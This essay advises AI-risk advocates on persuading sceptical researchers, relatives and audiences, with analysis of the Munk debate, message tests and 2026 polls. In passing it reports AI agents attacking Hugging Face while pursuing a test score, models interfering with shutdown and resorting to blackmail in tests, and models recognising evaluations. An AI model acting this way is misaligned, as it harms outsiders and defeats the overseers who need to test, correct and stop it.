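The institute asked both groups to find cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, while a finding that AI lacked these abilities would reassure the concerned group. But learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects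 and progress in many AI capabilities weren't strong cruxes for either side, although people often argue about them. Another informative question was whether participants' own peers would change their minds, which suggests that a researcher may sometimes be easier to reach through a colleague.

Talking to researchers may still be useful despite these results. The institute had chosen people who strongly disagreed, and many of Gates's interviewees had never heard of AI alignment. But an advocate shouldn't expect to persuade a committed sceptic in an hour when 80 hours wasn't enough.

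Advocates may not need to persuade sceptics that the risk is higher. Several sceptics didn't find their own estimates reassuring. One called a 1 per cent risk high, and another said that policy should be the same at 1 per cent as at 25, because both were "too damn high". The estimates also covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. When the institute asked about a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being, the median estimates were 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 for the concerned group. It therefore helps to ask a sceptic which outcome they doubt.

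### Finding a crux in one conversation

Suppose a researcher tells an advocate that systems like today's can't lead to superintelligence. This is a common view. Koçak and colleagues found that one of the main optimistic arguments was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Responding with a list of what the newest models can do could start a long dispute about benchmarks without changing how worried the researcher is.

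The advocate first asks what the sceptic means by "can't". "Do you think language models won't get there, or that nothing will for a very long time?" She says language models won't, because she thinks models trained mainly on text are unreliable at long tasks and somebody will have to invent a different approach. The advocate restates her view in their own words until she agrees with the summary. People are sometimes less certain than they first sound. Of the 30 researchers who told Gates at some point that advanced AI would never happen, nine also gave an estimate of when it might.

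The advocate then asks her to suppose she is wrong. "Say someone finds that new approach in ten years. Would you be worried then?" If she said yes, their disagreement would be about timing, and they could discuss whether ten years is long enough to prepare. Instead she says, "Not especially. People would test it and fix whatever went wrong, as they do now." Her opening objection wasn't her crux, since dropping it wouldn't change her conclusion, but without this question the advocate could have spent the whole conversation on it.

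The sceptic's causal belief that testing will catch dangerous behaviour in time matters more. The advocate asks what would make her doubt it. She says she would need to see something really dangerous, which is too vague to check, so they work out an example together. In the example, an outside evaluator finds a model that behaves well in tests but badly in use, and the developer retrains it several times without fixing the problem. She agrees that this would bother her.

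They can then check how much it would bother her, using the rule that today's estimate has to equal the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no)

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the answer to some question will be yes. A yes would raise her estimate to 3.37 per cent and a no would lower it to 0.41 per cent. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to about her current estimate (0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1). If she says instead that a yes would raise her estimate to 3 per cent but a no would leave it at 1, her estimates are inconsistent. Either a no should reassure her a little, or her present estimate is too low. The advocate doesn't need to do this arithmetic during the conversation,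 but should ask how each answer would change her estimate. A question is a good crux if the answers would lead her to quite different estimates and she isn't already sure what the answer will be.

The advocate also has to say what would change their own mind. They might say, "If developers could remove this kind of behaviour and it stayed gone through several generations of more capable models, I'd think the danger was much smaller." An advocate who can't think of anything shouldn't expect the researcher to try. Preparing an answer also exposes weak points in the advocate's own case. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) records that Gates learned a lot about gaps in their own understanding from the interviews. It also lists friendliness and familiarity with the arguments among the things that help an interviewer.

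The advocate can send a sceptical researcher a published evaluation of a recent model and ask what is wrong with it, or how she would design a harder one. She knows more about this than the advocate does, so her criticism will be useful even if she never becomes more worried. The advocate could also ask what she thinks companies should have to do if the risk is only 1 per cent. She may support independent testing without accepting anything else the advocate believes.

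### What researchers believe now

Researchers had started to take the subject more seriously before the events of 2026. In AI Impacts' late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. Their median estimate of when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people had moved from 2060 to 2047 in a year.

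In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, and about 70 per cent opposed halting research towards it until people could fully control such systems. The researcher in the example is therefore fairly typical, and she will probably refuse if an advocate asks her to support a halt.

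In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, also from early 2025, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These results are compatible, since someone can doubt that today's methods will reach general intelligence and still think the risks deserve attention. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Explaining these ideas may therefore help, though people who were already worried may simply have read more about them.

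Both 2025 surveys are out of date in an important way because they came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The 1,200 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* show that concern is common inside the leading companies, but people chose whether to sign, so the letter can't show what a typical researcher thinks.

The July attack badly weakens the objection that loss of control is purely theoretical. It fits the first argument in Gates's interviews quite closely, since the agents pursued a high test score in a way that OpenAI hadn't intended. Some interviewees had expected testing to catch such problems before release. This one came to light before release, but the harm began during the test itself, so testers now have to protect outsiders from the systems they are testing.

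Sceptics who said language models could never reason have also had to weaken that claim. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved enough problems to earn gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have improved a great deal since. Amodei says AI has begun to help build its own successors, which makes it harder to argue that AI won't contribute to AI research, though a sceptic can fairly ask for evidence that doesn't come from an AI company.

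None of this settles whether current methods will lead to superintelligence, or whether a much more capable system would have goals that required killing people. The attack even gives LeCun's side some support, because people discovered what the agents had done, stopped them and repaired the damage. It is closer to the demonstration the forecasting sceptics asked for than anything they had seen in 2023, but breaking out of a test environment is different from copying oneself and avoiding shutdown. When a researcher points this out, the advocate should agree, and ask what she would expect to see before a failure that was harder to repair.

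## Preparing for personal conversations, interviews and public debates

Friends and relatives seldom have objections as well developed as a researcher's, and they usually haven't asked to discuss AI. The Center for AI Safety, PauseAI and ControlAI each publish advice for supporters on these conversations. Their advice overlaps, but they disagree about how much fear a speaker should show.

### What the three guides advise

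All three organisations tell advocates to avoid jargon, begin with something the listener already recognises and suggest something the listener can do. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* recommends simple words partly because many of the people PauseAI wants to reach aren't native English speakers. *Meta alignment communication guide* recommends giving a short definition straight away for any term an advocate can't avoid.

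The Center for AI Safety has the most to say about listening. It treats common worries as openings to discuss AI risk more broadly. Someone worried about unemployment may fear losing control over their own life, and someone worried about bias may doubt that AI learns what people want it to learn. An advocate can read too much into these worries, since a person who fears for their job may only be worried about paying the mortgage. The word "control" also causes misunderstandings. A friend who agrees that AI is out of control may mean that big companies have too much power, so it helps to ask what they mean.

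| | Center for AI Safety | PauseAI | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Be genuine, but don't scare people for the sake of it | Show worry and anger | Stay calm and reasonable |
| Experts | Admit that they disagree | Defer to them, citing polls and surveys | Quote company heads, scientists and governments |
| When to raise extinction | After real incidents | After familiar uses of AI, without hiding how worried you are | After today's systems and near-term concerns |
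| What to offer | Writing to representatives and voting on the issue | A sense of personal responsibility, and hope | Concrete next steps or ways to learn more |

PauseAI and ControlAI differ less in how they raise extinction than their reputations suggest. PauseAI rejects "tactical self-censorship", but its handbook for spokespeople, *Core messaging and talking points*, advises them to start with AI that writes emails or replaces customer service workers, not with science fiction. ControlAI names extinction to every politician it briefs, yet its *Talking to friends and the public* leaves the longer-term risks until the third stage of the conversation, which many conversations will not reach. To follow this order and still be candid, an advocate can mention the larger fear in a clause near the start, as Mowshowitz suggests.

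PauseAI wants its supporters to show emotion because it thinks this gives listeners permission to feel something too. ControlAI worries more about sounding like someone who has read too much science fiction. *Communications in hard mode*, by a writer who joined MIRI's communications team, describes a continuing debate there about the same question. The writer thinks empathy helps people endure a fear, which frees them to work on the problem behind it, but accepts that it means losing some scientific respectability. Neither side cites an experiment on conversations about AI. Close relatives will probably notice if a campaigner hides their worry, but a stranger at a street stall can't tell whether an upset campaigner has good judgement.

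PauseAI also tells supporters to make individuals feel responsible, because "there are no adults in the room". This could backfire. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* warns against moralising about actions people can't take, as when a vaccination campaign blames people who can't afford the vaccine. Asking a friend to send one email is safer than telling them the outcome depends on them.

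Supporters should check the guides' facts before repeating them. An earlier, shorter version of the Center for AI Safety's *How to Talk About AI Safety* used self-driving car crashes as an example and reassured people that engineers and policymakers were already developing safeguards. The current version has newer incidents and asks listeners to act. It also says that the US AI Safety Institute is testing major models, but the Trump administration renamed that body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

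ControlAI's guide has supporters say they aren't asking for "a specially hard regime for AI", an odd description of a campaign that now seeks to ban superintelligence. The median forecast in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 2047, which doesn't support the claim in PauseAI's handbook that surveys consistently show most AI researchers expect transformative AI within a decade. PauseAI's own strategy gives better advice, which is to avoid predicting when such systems will arrive.

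### A relative who says "just switch it off"

Over lunch, a woman tells her uncle that she is worried about AI, and he says, "If it misbehaves, just switch it off." A weak reply would be, "It'll be far smarter than us, so it will have thought of that. It'll copy itself all over the internet." This might turn out to be true, but he would first have to believe, on her word alone, in a machine far smarter than people. The reply also makes his suggestion sound stupid, although an off switch is a sensible thing to want.

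A better answer would be: "You're right about today's systems, and I want all of them to have an off switch. But somebody has to notice the problem and be willing to use the switch. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies before anyone stopped them. If hospitals and banks depended on a system like that, who would switch it off, and how sure would they need to be?"

This answer starts with what he gets right and gives him a real event he can look up. It also asks him about people's reluctance to act, which he knows from experience, so he doesn't have to guess how cunning a machine might be. Jan Kulveit, a Czech alignment researcher, gave a similar answer in an interview around 2023. He said people could hypothetically shut down the New York Stock Exchange, but it would be practically impossible because enough people would always defend it. Kulveit looks for small, familiar versions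 of a large problem so that correct intuitions about them carry over.

The stock exchange example shows why people might not want to switch a system off, but not why the system might resist. If the uncle asks about that, his niece can say that the system can't finish its task once it's off. She can mention that some models have interfered with shutdown in researchers' tests, but she should add that those situations were artificial. Then she can tell him what she is afraid of: "I think we could lose control for good, and that could kill everyone. I don't know how likely it is." She can suggest writing to his representative if he's still interested, or let him change the subject if he isn't.

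*How to talk to people about AI threat* recommends telling people only what they want to learn at that moment, and answering the question they actually asked. An advocate using ControlAI's "bridging technique" instead acknowledges the other person's point, then moves to a core message. In ControlAI's example, the advocate responds to someone who doubts that the risk is real by saying that AI company executives are worried. That reply addresses the doubt, but a quotation from Sam Altman wouldn't help someone who asked about off switches.

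### What common analogies explain, and where they mislead

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023) collects 55 analogies for AI. Maas doesn't call any of them simply wrong, because an analogy can suit one purpose and not another. But each one obscures something about AI, and people easily forget that they could have chosen a different one. Analogies may have only a modest effect on opinion. Maas cites a 2011 study in which participants read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read the "beast" version were more likely to recommend law-and-order measures, but a majority in each group preferred those measures.

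Comparing AI to nuclear weapons helps explain why scientists might warn about their own work and why rival countries might accept limits. The comparison also makes AI sound like a strategic asset, which can encourage a race. It is imperfect, too, because a warhead does nothing until someone launches it and can't be copied like software. Making Science Public (2024) quotes a further criticism, that nuclear-style rules would protect technology companies from competition without preventing anyone from building powerful AI.

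ControlAI's guide compares AI to nuclear power and says that early scientists designed containment, cooling and fail-safes before reactors were operating. However, the first reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942, had emergency control rods but no containment building or cooling system. A listener who knows this may start to doubt the rest of the argument.

Advocates use evolution to explain risks from both an AI system's capabilities and its goals. Kulveit can't say exactly how a much more capable system would defeat us. To explain why, he compares people to chimpanzees, who can't understand what happens when a tranquilliser injection hits them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* points out that evolution gave people a sex drive that led them to reproduce, but people use contraception. In the same way, training might give an AI system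 a drive that later stops matching what its developers wanted.

Another commenter objected that developers choose what to build rather than picking at random from possible minds, and that they can test and retrain it, which evolution never did. The contraception example shows that such a mismatch can happen, but is little evidence of how often it will happen in AI. It also won't help with a listener who rejects evolution.

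García Martínez uses the line "grown, not built" with parliamentarians. It can suggest that a model develops by itself, when a company chooses the data, the scoring and the release date. Maas similarly objects that "black box" can hide human decisions and make the technology seem unalterable. Listeners who hear PauseAI's phrase "digital brains" will wonder whether the brains are conscious, so PauseAI has to explain in its next talking point that AI doesn't need to be sentient to be dangerous. Advocates who want to avoid such language could start with the work of Inie, Zukerman and Bender. According to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025), they identify eight ways of describing AI as if it were human and give advice on avoiding them.

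Kulveit's own explanation is longer but more accurate. He says that knowing how each of a model's tens of billions of numbers affects the next reveals little about the whole, just as knowing how a neuron works doesn't explain human thought.

Comparisons with bridges, cars and medicines show that it is ordinary to want proof of safety, but they treat AI as a product. Maas notes that product-safety rules may miss risks that arise during development, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Also, unlike drugs in a trial, some AI models have recognised that researchers were testing them. The Rockefeller Foundation warns that metaphors such as "an FDA for AI", which refers to the American medicines regulator, can distract people from what is new about the technology.

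### Preparing for an interview or a talk

Kulveit turned down most interview requests but spoke to Czech newspapers, public radio, national television and popular podcasts. He considered this a good way to experiment, since a clumsy phrase was unlikely to spread beyond Czech speakers. He aimed to explain the risk and answer questions, and was optimistic that, with enough attention, much of the public could roughly understand it.

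An advocate should first decide what the interview is for. *Best practices for risk communication* calls "inform people about AI risk" too vague a goal, because it specifies neither an audience nor an action for them to take. A clearer goal makes it easier to choose two or three points. If the advocate makes eight, an editor will choose which ones to broadcast. For a local radio interview, the points could be that companies are trying to build AI they may not be able to control, that this could kill everyone, and that listeners can ask their representative to support a particular bill.

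The advocate can then list the hardest questions and answer them aloud, preferably to a friend who disagrees and interrupts, because a sentence that looks fine on paper may be too long to say in one breath. Practising with other people can also build confidence. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of a PauseAI gathering, describes a programme of sign-making, presentations by local organisers, lobbying training, meetings and a protest. The participant found it productive and motivating, and came away more supportive of PauseAI's approach, but the account doesn't show whether anyone spoke better afterwards.

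Interviewers sometimes build a mistake into a question. A harmless mistake isn't worth the time to correct, but if an interviewer says, "So you want to ban AI," an advocate who supports a ban on superintelligence can answer, "No, only systems far more capable than people. I think those could kill everyone, and I can tell you why." This corrects the mistake in one sentence without weakening the main claim.

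When an interviewer asked Kulveit how to picture the threat, he avoided describing one scenario in detail because he thought the interviewer would find a way to prevent it and conclude that the problem was solved. This is a reasonable worry, but an advocate who offers no example can sound evasive. It is better to give one briefly and say that it is one of many.

Uncertainty is difficult in an interview because people tend to want exact answers. PauseAI advises saying that there is a significant chance of things going wrong, and that this is enough reason to act. It also helps to say what isn't in doubt. An advocate could say, "Nobody knows the real odds. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at somewhere between 10 and 25 per cent, and his company is still building it." This is more informative than "Experts have a wide range of views, so it's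 hard to say." The advocate needs to say what Amodei's figure refers to, because a catastrophe for civilisation doesn't necessarily mean extinction.

Kulveit also preferred saying that people could lose control over the future to saying that "your kids will die". He thought terrified people don't see the problem clearly, and that fear of doom and the race to build AI reinforce each other. Even so, one resulting headline, in machine translation, had a scientist saying that AI "will destroy us more likely than nuclear war". An advocate can ask to check quotations before publication, but some reporters will refuse, so it's safest to assume any sentence could become the headline.

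### The Munk Debate and its vote

A public debate adds an opponent trying to win over the same audience. On 22 June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued in Toronto for the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed it. In interviews on Munk Debates' podcast *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the debaters explained beforehand how they planned to argue.

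Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion, 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. Early figures put support at 61 per cent. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the final result as a three-point swing against the motion, which leaves support at 64 per cent. Although most voters still supported the motion, LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against it, won because the organisers award victory to the side that gains support.

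Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions. That figure is the net swing, and more people could have switched, in both directions. If 9 per cent of each camp had changed sides, for example, Bengio and Tegmark would have lost about six points and gained about three. The net swing would have been the same three points even though each side was equally good at converting its opponents, because a side that starts with a large majority has more supporters to lose.

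The swing could also come from who answered the email. If 400 people had replied at random, sampling error alone could have moved the result by about five points either way, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to reply. Even a perfect count would show only what people who had bought tickets to a debate about AI thought that night or soon afterwards, not what Canadians in general thought or whether anyone still agreed a month later. Surveys of people who attend public talks have similar limits.

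In the debate, the speakers often argued about different things. LeCun said there was no existential threat because engineers would keep AI under control, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that somebody would deal with it. The speakers also discussed how soon advanced AI would arrive and what governments should do, though neither was part of the motion. A debater can prevent some of this by saying at the start what the motion does and doesn't require.

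One commenter on the LessWrong post recommended doing that, and also warning the audience in advance about the other side's arguments. The commenter suggested saying that nobody had offered a compelling counterargument in ten years, which would have sounded arrogant with LeCun on the stage. It would be better to state his argument fairly and then explain the doubt about it.

Advocates also need to take care with numbers. The post had listed 10 to 50 per cent as Bengio's estimate of existential risk. Bengio corrected this in the comments, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Since a sympathetic writer made this mistake, many people in the hall probably did too.

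Supporters can also misjudge how well their own side is doing. The post's author thought Bengio and Tegmark had far stronger arguments and was surprised that they lost. A commenter who watched the same debate thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points and that Tegmark relied on straw men and appeals to authority. Someone preparing for a debate should rehearse in front of people who don't already agree and ask them which side they found more convincing.

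LeCun's most reassuring argument in 2023 was that nobody would be stupid enough to build an AI system they couldn't control. A debater can now answer that OpenAI didn't set out to build agents that would attack other companies.

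## What message tests show about the public

A debate audience's vote is a poor guide to what the wider public thinks. Three later studies measured more carefully how people respond to warnings about AI, and at first they seem to disagree. In one, Americans ranked extinction last among six message themes. In the other two, people viewed AI more negatively after hearing or reading warnings.

The studies measured different things. Someone can prefer one message to another, believe a claim, rank AI high among the country's problems, or take action, such as writing to a representative. Doing one of these doesn't guarantee that they will do the next.

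### The Seismic test

Trippenbach and colleagues, who want campaigners to lead with jobs and children, ran their test online on 20 and 21 October 2025 with 1,063 people in the United States. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

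They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the strongest and the weakest. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. On average, each person saw each message a little over three times. The simplest way to score a message is:

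score = (times picked as strongest − times picked as weakest) ÷ times shown

Scores range from −1 (everyone always picked the message as weakest) to 1 (everyone always picked it as strongest). Forcing people to choose is useful because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give nearly all of them high marks.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. The three messages about children had similar scores, so the exact wording probably matters less for a campaigner who uses that theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the weakest, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score.

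Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups but fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An AI-designed weapon could also kill enormous numbers of people, so the public didn't reject every kind of catastrophe equally.

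Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could greatly lower its average. "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it lowered the score of the whole mental-health theme. The other two messages averaged about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme matters more than the way a message presents it, but they acknowledge that they tested very few of the possible messages. Better sentences about extinction might have scored higher.

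### How a message can come last and still work

MaxDiff scores compare messages only with each other, so they can't show whether any of them works. Suppose 1,000 people each see the same four messages once and pick the strongest and the weakest. Researchers then show each message on its own to a new group and count how many people write to their representative. In a group that sees no message, 5 per cent write. The table shows two possible outcomes, using all invented numbers.

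| Message (invented numbers) | Picked as strongest | Picked as weakest | Score | Wrote, outcome A | Wrote, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 400 | 100 | +0.30 | 10% | 6% |
| Children | 350 | 150 | +0.20 | 9% | 5% |
| Weapons | 150 | 300 | −0.15 | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction | 100 | 450 | −0.35 | 7% | 3% |

In outcome A, the extinction message comes last but still gets two more people in every hundred to write, while in outcome B it discourages people from writing. The MaxDiff scores are identical in both outcomes. The scores also have to add up to zero, so even if all four messages were excellent, some would almost certainly have negative scores.

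An average can also hide an enthusiastic minority. In the example, 100 people thought the extinction message strongest. A group looking for a few hundred committed volunteers may care more about those 100 than about the 450 who thought it weakest. Trippenbach and colleagues want AI to matter to a much larger part of the public, so the average is more relevant to them.

If an advocate has only one sentence to say to an American they know nothing about, their results are a good reason to make it about jobs rather than extinction. But their ranking can't establish their conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", because a theme can rank below others and still be effective.

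### An evening at Harvard

The Harvard survey compared people's views before and after they heard the argument at length. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin had collected objections beforehand, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

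About 180 people attended the event, and 89 of them completed an anonymous survey both before and after it. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges such as 40 to 60 per cent. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people, 54 of the 89, chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

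*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks down these changes by how much people said they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Previous familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
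| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 12-point rise among the 15 people who knew little comes from nine of them. The ranges in the middle of the scale are 20 points wide, so the group's average would rise by about 12 points if each of the nine moved up one range. None of the ten self-described experts moved up. They might have heard the arguments before, or been more impressed by Kestin's objections, but only two of them changed their answer.

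Soares had a stake in the result, since he gave the talk, co-wrote the book it was based on and wrote the paper with Kestin. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone. Before it began, 93 per cent of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of the American voters shown the same statement in a 2023 poll.

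The study also had no control group, such as people who attended a different lecture and answered the same questions twice. The overall rise is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but some people may have raised their estimates because they had just listened to a persuasive speaker for an hour and could tell what answer he wanted. Another 40 people answered the first survey but weren't matched to a second one, and some of them may have left early because they disliked what they heard.

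Still, none of the 15 attendees who knew little lowered their estimate, which is some encouragement for advocates who fear that talk of extinction will put newcomers off. But the people most likely to be put off probably didn't attend.

### Human-like wording and alarming articles

The third study was a randomised experiment that was not tied to promoting a book. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly wanted to test the complaint that describing AI as if it were human misleads people. Between January and May 2026, they recruited 900 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They analysed the answers of 815 who had no background in computer science and passed a reading test.

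Four groups read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half the readers got articles that described the systems in human terms, and half got plainer wording. For example, one version said nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other said nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading.

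Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which show how many times more likely the results would be if the wording had an effect than if it had none. With the two kinds of AI combined, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Saying that a model "decided" something is therefore unlikely to change a listener's opinion of AI much. The experiment can't rule out a gradual effect from years of such language, and the wording may still be inaccurate.

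A fifth group of 97 people instead read warnings from the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a New York Times interview with Geoffrey Hinton after he left Google, and Anthropic's account of models that resorted to blackmail in tests. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that a single reading session could change views at all. The table shows how this group's average answers changed on three five-point scales, and how much the averages changed in the four groups that read neutral articles.

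| What people rated | Before warnings | After warnings | Change | Change in the neutral groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (higher is better) | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Agreement that people could lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

The evidence that the warnings changed the first two ratings is strong, with Bayes factors of about 147,000 and 37, but the changes were small. A drop of 0.40 is a tenth of the scale's range, and both drops were smaller than the half point that Hou and colleagues had treated as a small but meaningful effect. The effect of the warnings looks slightly larger when compared with the neutral groups, who became a little more favourable towards AI. On both ratings, the gap between the warned readers and the average neutral group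 grew by about half a point.

People agreed slightly less with statements about loss of control after reading about the danger, probably because the statements changed. Before reading, they considered mild statements, such as that humans may rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterwards they considered much stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group but fell least among those who had read the warnings, so the warnings may have made the stronger statements more believable. However, Hou and colleagues didn't test the difference between the groups, and their comparison of the warned readers before and after was inconclusive. They also changed the questions about safety testing, but confidence in testing rose in all the neutral groups, so harder questions are unlikely to explain why it fell among the warned readers.

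Advocates of plain speaking can't cite this result as evidence for using the word "extinction", because the articles also covered misinformation and blackmail, and nobody tested the parts separately. Participants earned $16.50 for reading carefully and answering questions, so advocates handing out leaflets can't count on the same attention.

### Why the results seem to conflict

| Study | Preferring a message | Believing a claim | Ranking AI against other issues | Acting |
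|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic test, 2025 | Measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured, though people judged which messages would prompt them to act |
| Harvard event, 2026 | Not measured | Measured | Not measured, though people said whether AI should be a global priority | Not measured |
| New York University experiment, 2026 | Not measured | Measured | Not measured | Not measured |

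The Seismic test compared extinction with jobs, children and other themes. The Harvard survey compared people's answers with those they had given an hour earlier, and the New York University experiment did much the same with its warned readers. The same person could, without contradiction, find a message about jobs stronger than one about extinction, then raise their estimate of the risk after listening to Soares for an hour.

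The amount of explanation also differed. A reader of one sentence about extinction has to supply every step of the argument, while the Harvard audience heard many of the steps and could ask about the rest. But length can't account for the whole difference, since Hoes and Gilardi slightly changed people's ratings with just five headlines and their opening lines.

None of the three studies recorded whether anyone signed a petition, gave money or contacted a representative. Trippenbach and colleagues came closest by asking about action, but people are often wrong about what would get them to act. People in their focus groups often thought it was up to them to retrain, so the highest-ranked theme could lead more of them to retrain than to contact their representative.

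### What polls found after the July incidents

The Seismic test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and both later studies had also finished before the attack. More recent opinion polls show what people think, but they can't show which message persuaded them.

Three polls from September 2026 found widespread concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that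 most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more people worried about humans using AI to harm others.

It is hard to tell how much of this concern the July attack caused, because pollsters had asked few of these questions just before it. Quinnipiac asked one in both March and September, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives had changed little, at 53 per cent in September. But people could become more afraid of losing control of AI without expecting it to do more harm in their own daily lives.

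Support for regulation has grown slightly from a high level. In October, 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12 per cent wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents wanted more regulation. The July attack may not be the only reason for the increase, since those ten months also included a long election campaign.

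Most people wanted more regulation even before July. In an earlier survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. In May, CBS News (2026) reported that two-thirds of Americans doubted government policy would ensure people used AI appropriately. An advocate talking to a stranger can therefore usually assume some support for regulation, and can discuss which rules are needed or persuade the person to contact someone.

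Navigator Research found that more Americans wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but that it still ranked behind inflation and the economy. Seismic's five-country survey had found a similar ranking the year before.

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose chief worry about AI was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also mentioned the film *The Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A campaigner could probably get his attention by talking about jobs and might not need to persuade him that AI is dangerous. It would be harder to convince him that he could do something about it.

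### How the wording changes the answer

Quinnipiac's poll offers several figures for how many people fear AI itself. The headline figure, 73 per cent, combines the 38 per cent who were very concerned about human survival with the 35 per cent who were somewhat concerned. The question was only whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, so people could agree even if they thought the danger was remote. When people had to say which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. An advocate could quote 73, 38 or 33 per cent from the same poll, and a legislator's staff could easily find the other two figures.

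The wording matters just as much when pollsters ask about slowing down:

| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% said too fast |
| Quinnipiac | What American AI companies should do about the pace of development | 47% said slow down, and 30% said stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety |
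| CBS News | Whether to stop AI completely | Very few people wanted this |

Quinnipiac's 30 per cent and the small number in the CBS poll are compatible, because a halt that ends once powerful systems pass a safety evaluation is a much milder demand than stopping AI altogether. Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence can't use either figure to measure support for their policy, because neither question described it.

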